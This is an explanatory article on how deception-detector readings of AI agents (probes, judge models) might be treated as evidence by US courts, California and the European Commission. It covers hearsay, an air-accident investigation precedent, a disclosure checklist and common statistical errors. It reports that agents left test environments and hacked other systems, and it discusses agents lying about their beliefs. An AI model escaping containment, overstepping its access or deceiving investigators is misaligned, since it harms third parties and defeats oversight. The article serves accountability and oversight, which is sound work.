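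Bellin, who raised the hearsay objection to polygraphs, has proposed extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI as an alternative to Rule 707, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). A technician then couldn't tell the jury a judge model's verdict unless an exception applied, just as the technician generally can't repeat what a colleague said. Expert testimony would stay under Rule 702. The proposal fits a judge model's written verdict better than a probe's score, which is closer to a measurement than a statement. The change would make the agent's own explanation hearsay if the developer offered it to prove what the agent believed.

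### Evidence before regulators

A regulator can usually consider evidence that would be kept from a jury. The Administrative Procedure Act lets US federal agencies receive any oral or documentary evidence in formal hearings, though they should exclude irrelevant or repetitive material. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a benefits agency to rely on doctors' written reports that would have been hearsay in a trial.

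An agency's decision must still rest on reliable, probative and substantial evidence. The agency could receive a probe reading, use it to decide which transcripts to demand, and mention it in its findings. But if it fined the developer based on the reading alone, a court would have good reason to overturn the fine.

The regulator's own rules matter less if it has to go to court for a penalty. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, and must do so in a civil action. California's courts still require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted, a test derived from *Frye*. A state judge could therefore exclude a probe result that the Office of Emergency Services had already read in an incident report.

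The European Commission has more direct powers over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access for this through the model's ordinary interface or by further technical means, including the source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

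These powers could solve the access problem that outside investigators normally face. The Commission's experts could rerun an agent's transcript with evidence added or removed, and would not have to rely on a probe chosen by the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the lack of a standard procedure for developers to disclose evidence among the field's main gaps. A developer could also be fined for answering a formal request from the Commission with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so selecting favourable readings without explanation would be risky.

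EU law has no close equivalent of Rule 702 for the Commission's decisions. EU courts generally assess all the evidence freely, based on how reliable and credible it is. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. A weak reading may therefore get into the Commission's file easily, but the developer can challenge it before and after the decision.

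Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exemption is harder to rely on if the agent runs on a model already on sale. Neither the exemption nor the companies' duty to manage serious risks depends on proving that a model lied.

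### The air-accident precedent

Polygraph law mainly limits what a court hears. American air-accident law instead separates the investigation from the lawsuit. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to prevent future ones, not to decide who should pay. Federal law bars any part of the Board's accident report from evidence in a civil suit for damages from the accident.

The ban mainly covers the Board's analysis and its finding of probable cause. The Board's regulations exclude the investigators' separate factual reports from the protected report, so litigants may use them. Investigators can also testify about what they observed at the scene, but not about their opinion on the cause. Families and airlines then hire their own experts to interpret the same wreckage, measurements and maintenance records.

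An AI incident body could make a similar distinction. Both sides in a damages suit would have access to transcripts, network settings, model versions and re-run results. Neither side could use as evidence the body's conclusion about whether the agent was sincere, or any probe reading behind it. Investigators could then use a detector with a high error rate to look for problems without giving one side misleading evidence, and developers would have less reason to avoid running such detectors.

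Fact is harder to separate from interpretation when the reading comes from a model. A probe score is a measurement, but it depends on someone's choice of training examples and threshold, so it is partly an interpretation. It would be sensible to disclose the activations as facts and treat the claim "the model was lying" as a conclusion. The other side could then train its own probe.

An airline's opponent in court can examine a broken engine part, but the hacked company can't check a finding about the agent without the model's weights or supervised access to run it. If the law kept the investigators' conclusions out of court and the developer didn't share the model, the hacked company would be worse off than under the present rules.

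Congress gave this protection to an independent public body. No similar American law protects an AI developer's internal inquiry or the report of an evaluator it hires. If the protection covered a company's own account of its product, the company could publish reassuring conclusions and keep damaging ones from the jury. The case for borrowing the air-accident rule is therefore strongest for a public investigator with its own right of access.

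### What to disclose, and errors to avoid

Anyone who offers a model reading to a court or regulator should disclose:

1. The precise fact that the reading is supposed to prove, and why the logs don't settle it.
2. The model version, system prompt, settings and complete transcript, including any summaries that replaced earlier text.
3. How they found the transcript, and how many others they scanned.
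4. The detector itself, with its code, training examples and the method used to label lies.
5. The threshold, who chose it and when, and which replies they used to set it.
6. Both error rates at that threshold, the number of lies and honest statements behind each, and how similar those cases were to this one.
7. Every run on the disputed statement, with every detector tried, including inconclusive and contrary results.
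8. Any training of the model after the detector was built, and any training that used the detector's scores.
9. Who built and paid for the detector, and what access the other side has to repeat the test.

Some trade secrets may justify a confidentiality order, or supervised access instead of a copy of the weights, but they don't justify withholding the error rates or the list of runs.

Several errors are especially likely when someone summarises a reading for a judge or a board:

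- "The probe has a 1% false positive rate, so there is a 99% chance that the agent lied." With one deceptive transcript in 1,000, the chance is about 7%.
- "The probe did not flag the answer, so the agent was honest." A probe that detects 73.2% of lies misses more than a quarter of them. If the odds were even beforehand, an unflagged answer still has a 21% chance of being a lie.
- "The score was 0.9, so a lie is 90% likely." A score is not a probability unless someone has checked it against known cases like this one.
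- "Three detectors agree." If all three learned from the same mislabelled examples, they may share the same mistake.
- "The agent lied, so the developer is liable." The company still has to prove what the developer did or failed to do, and that this caused the damage.
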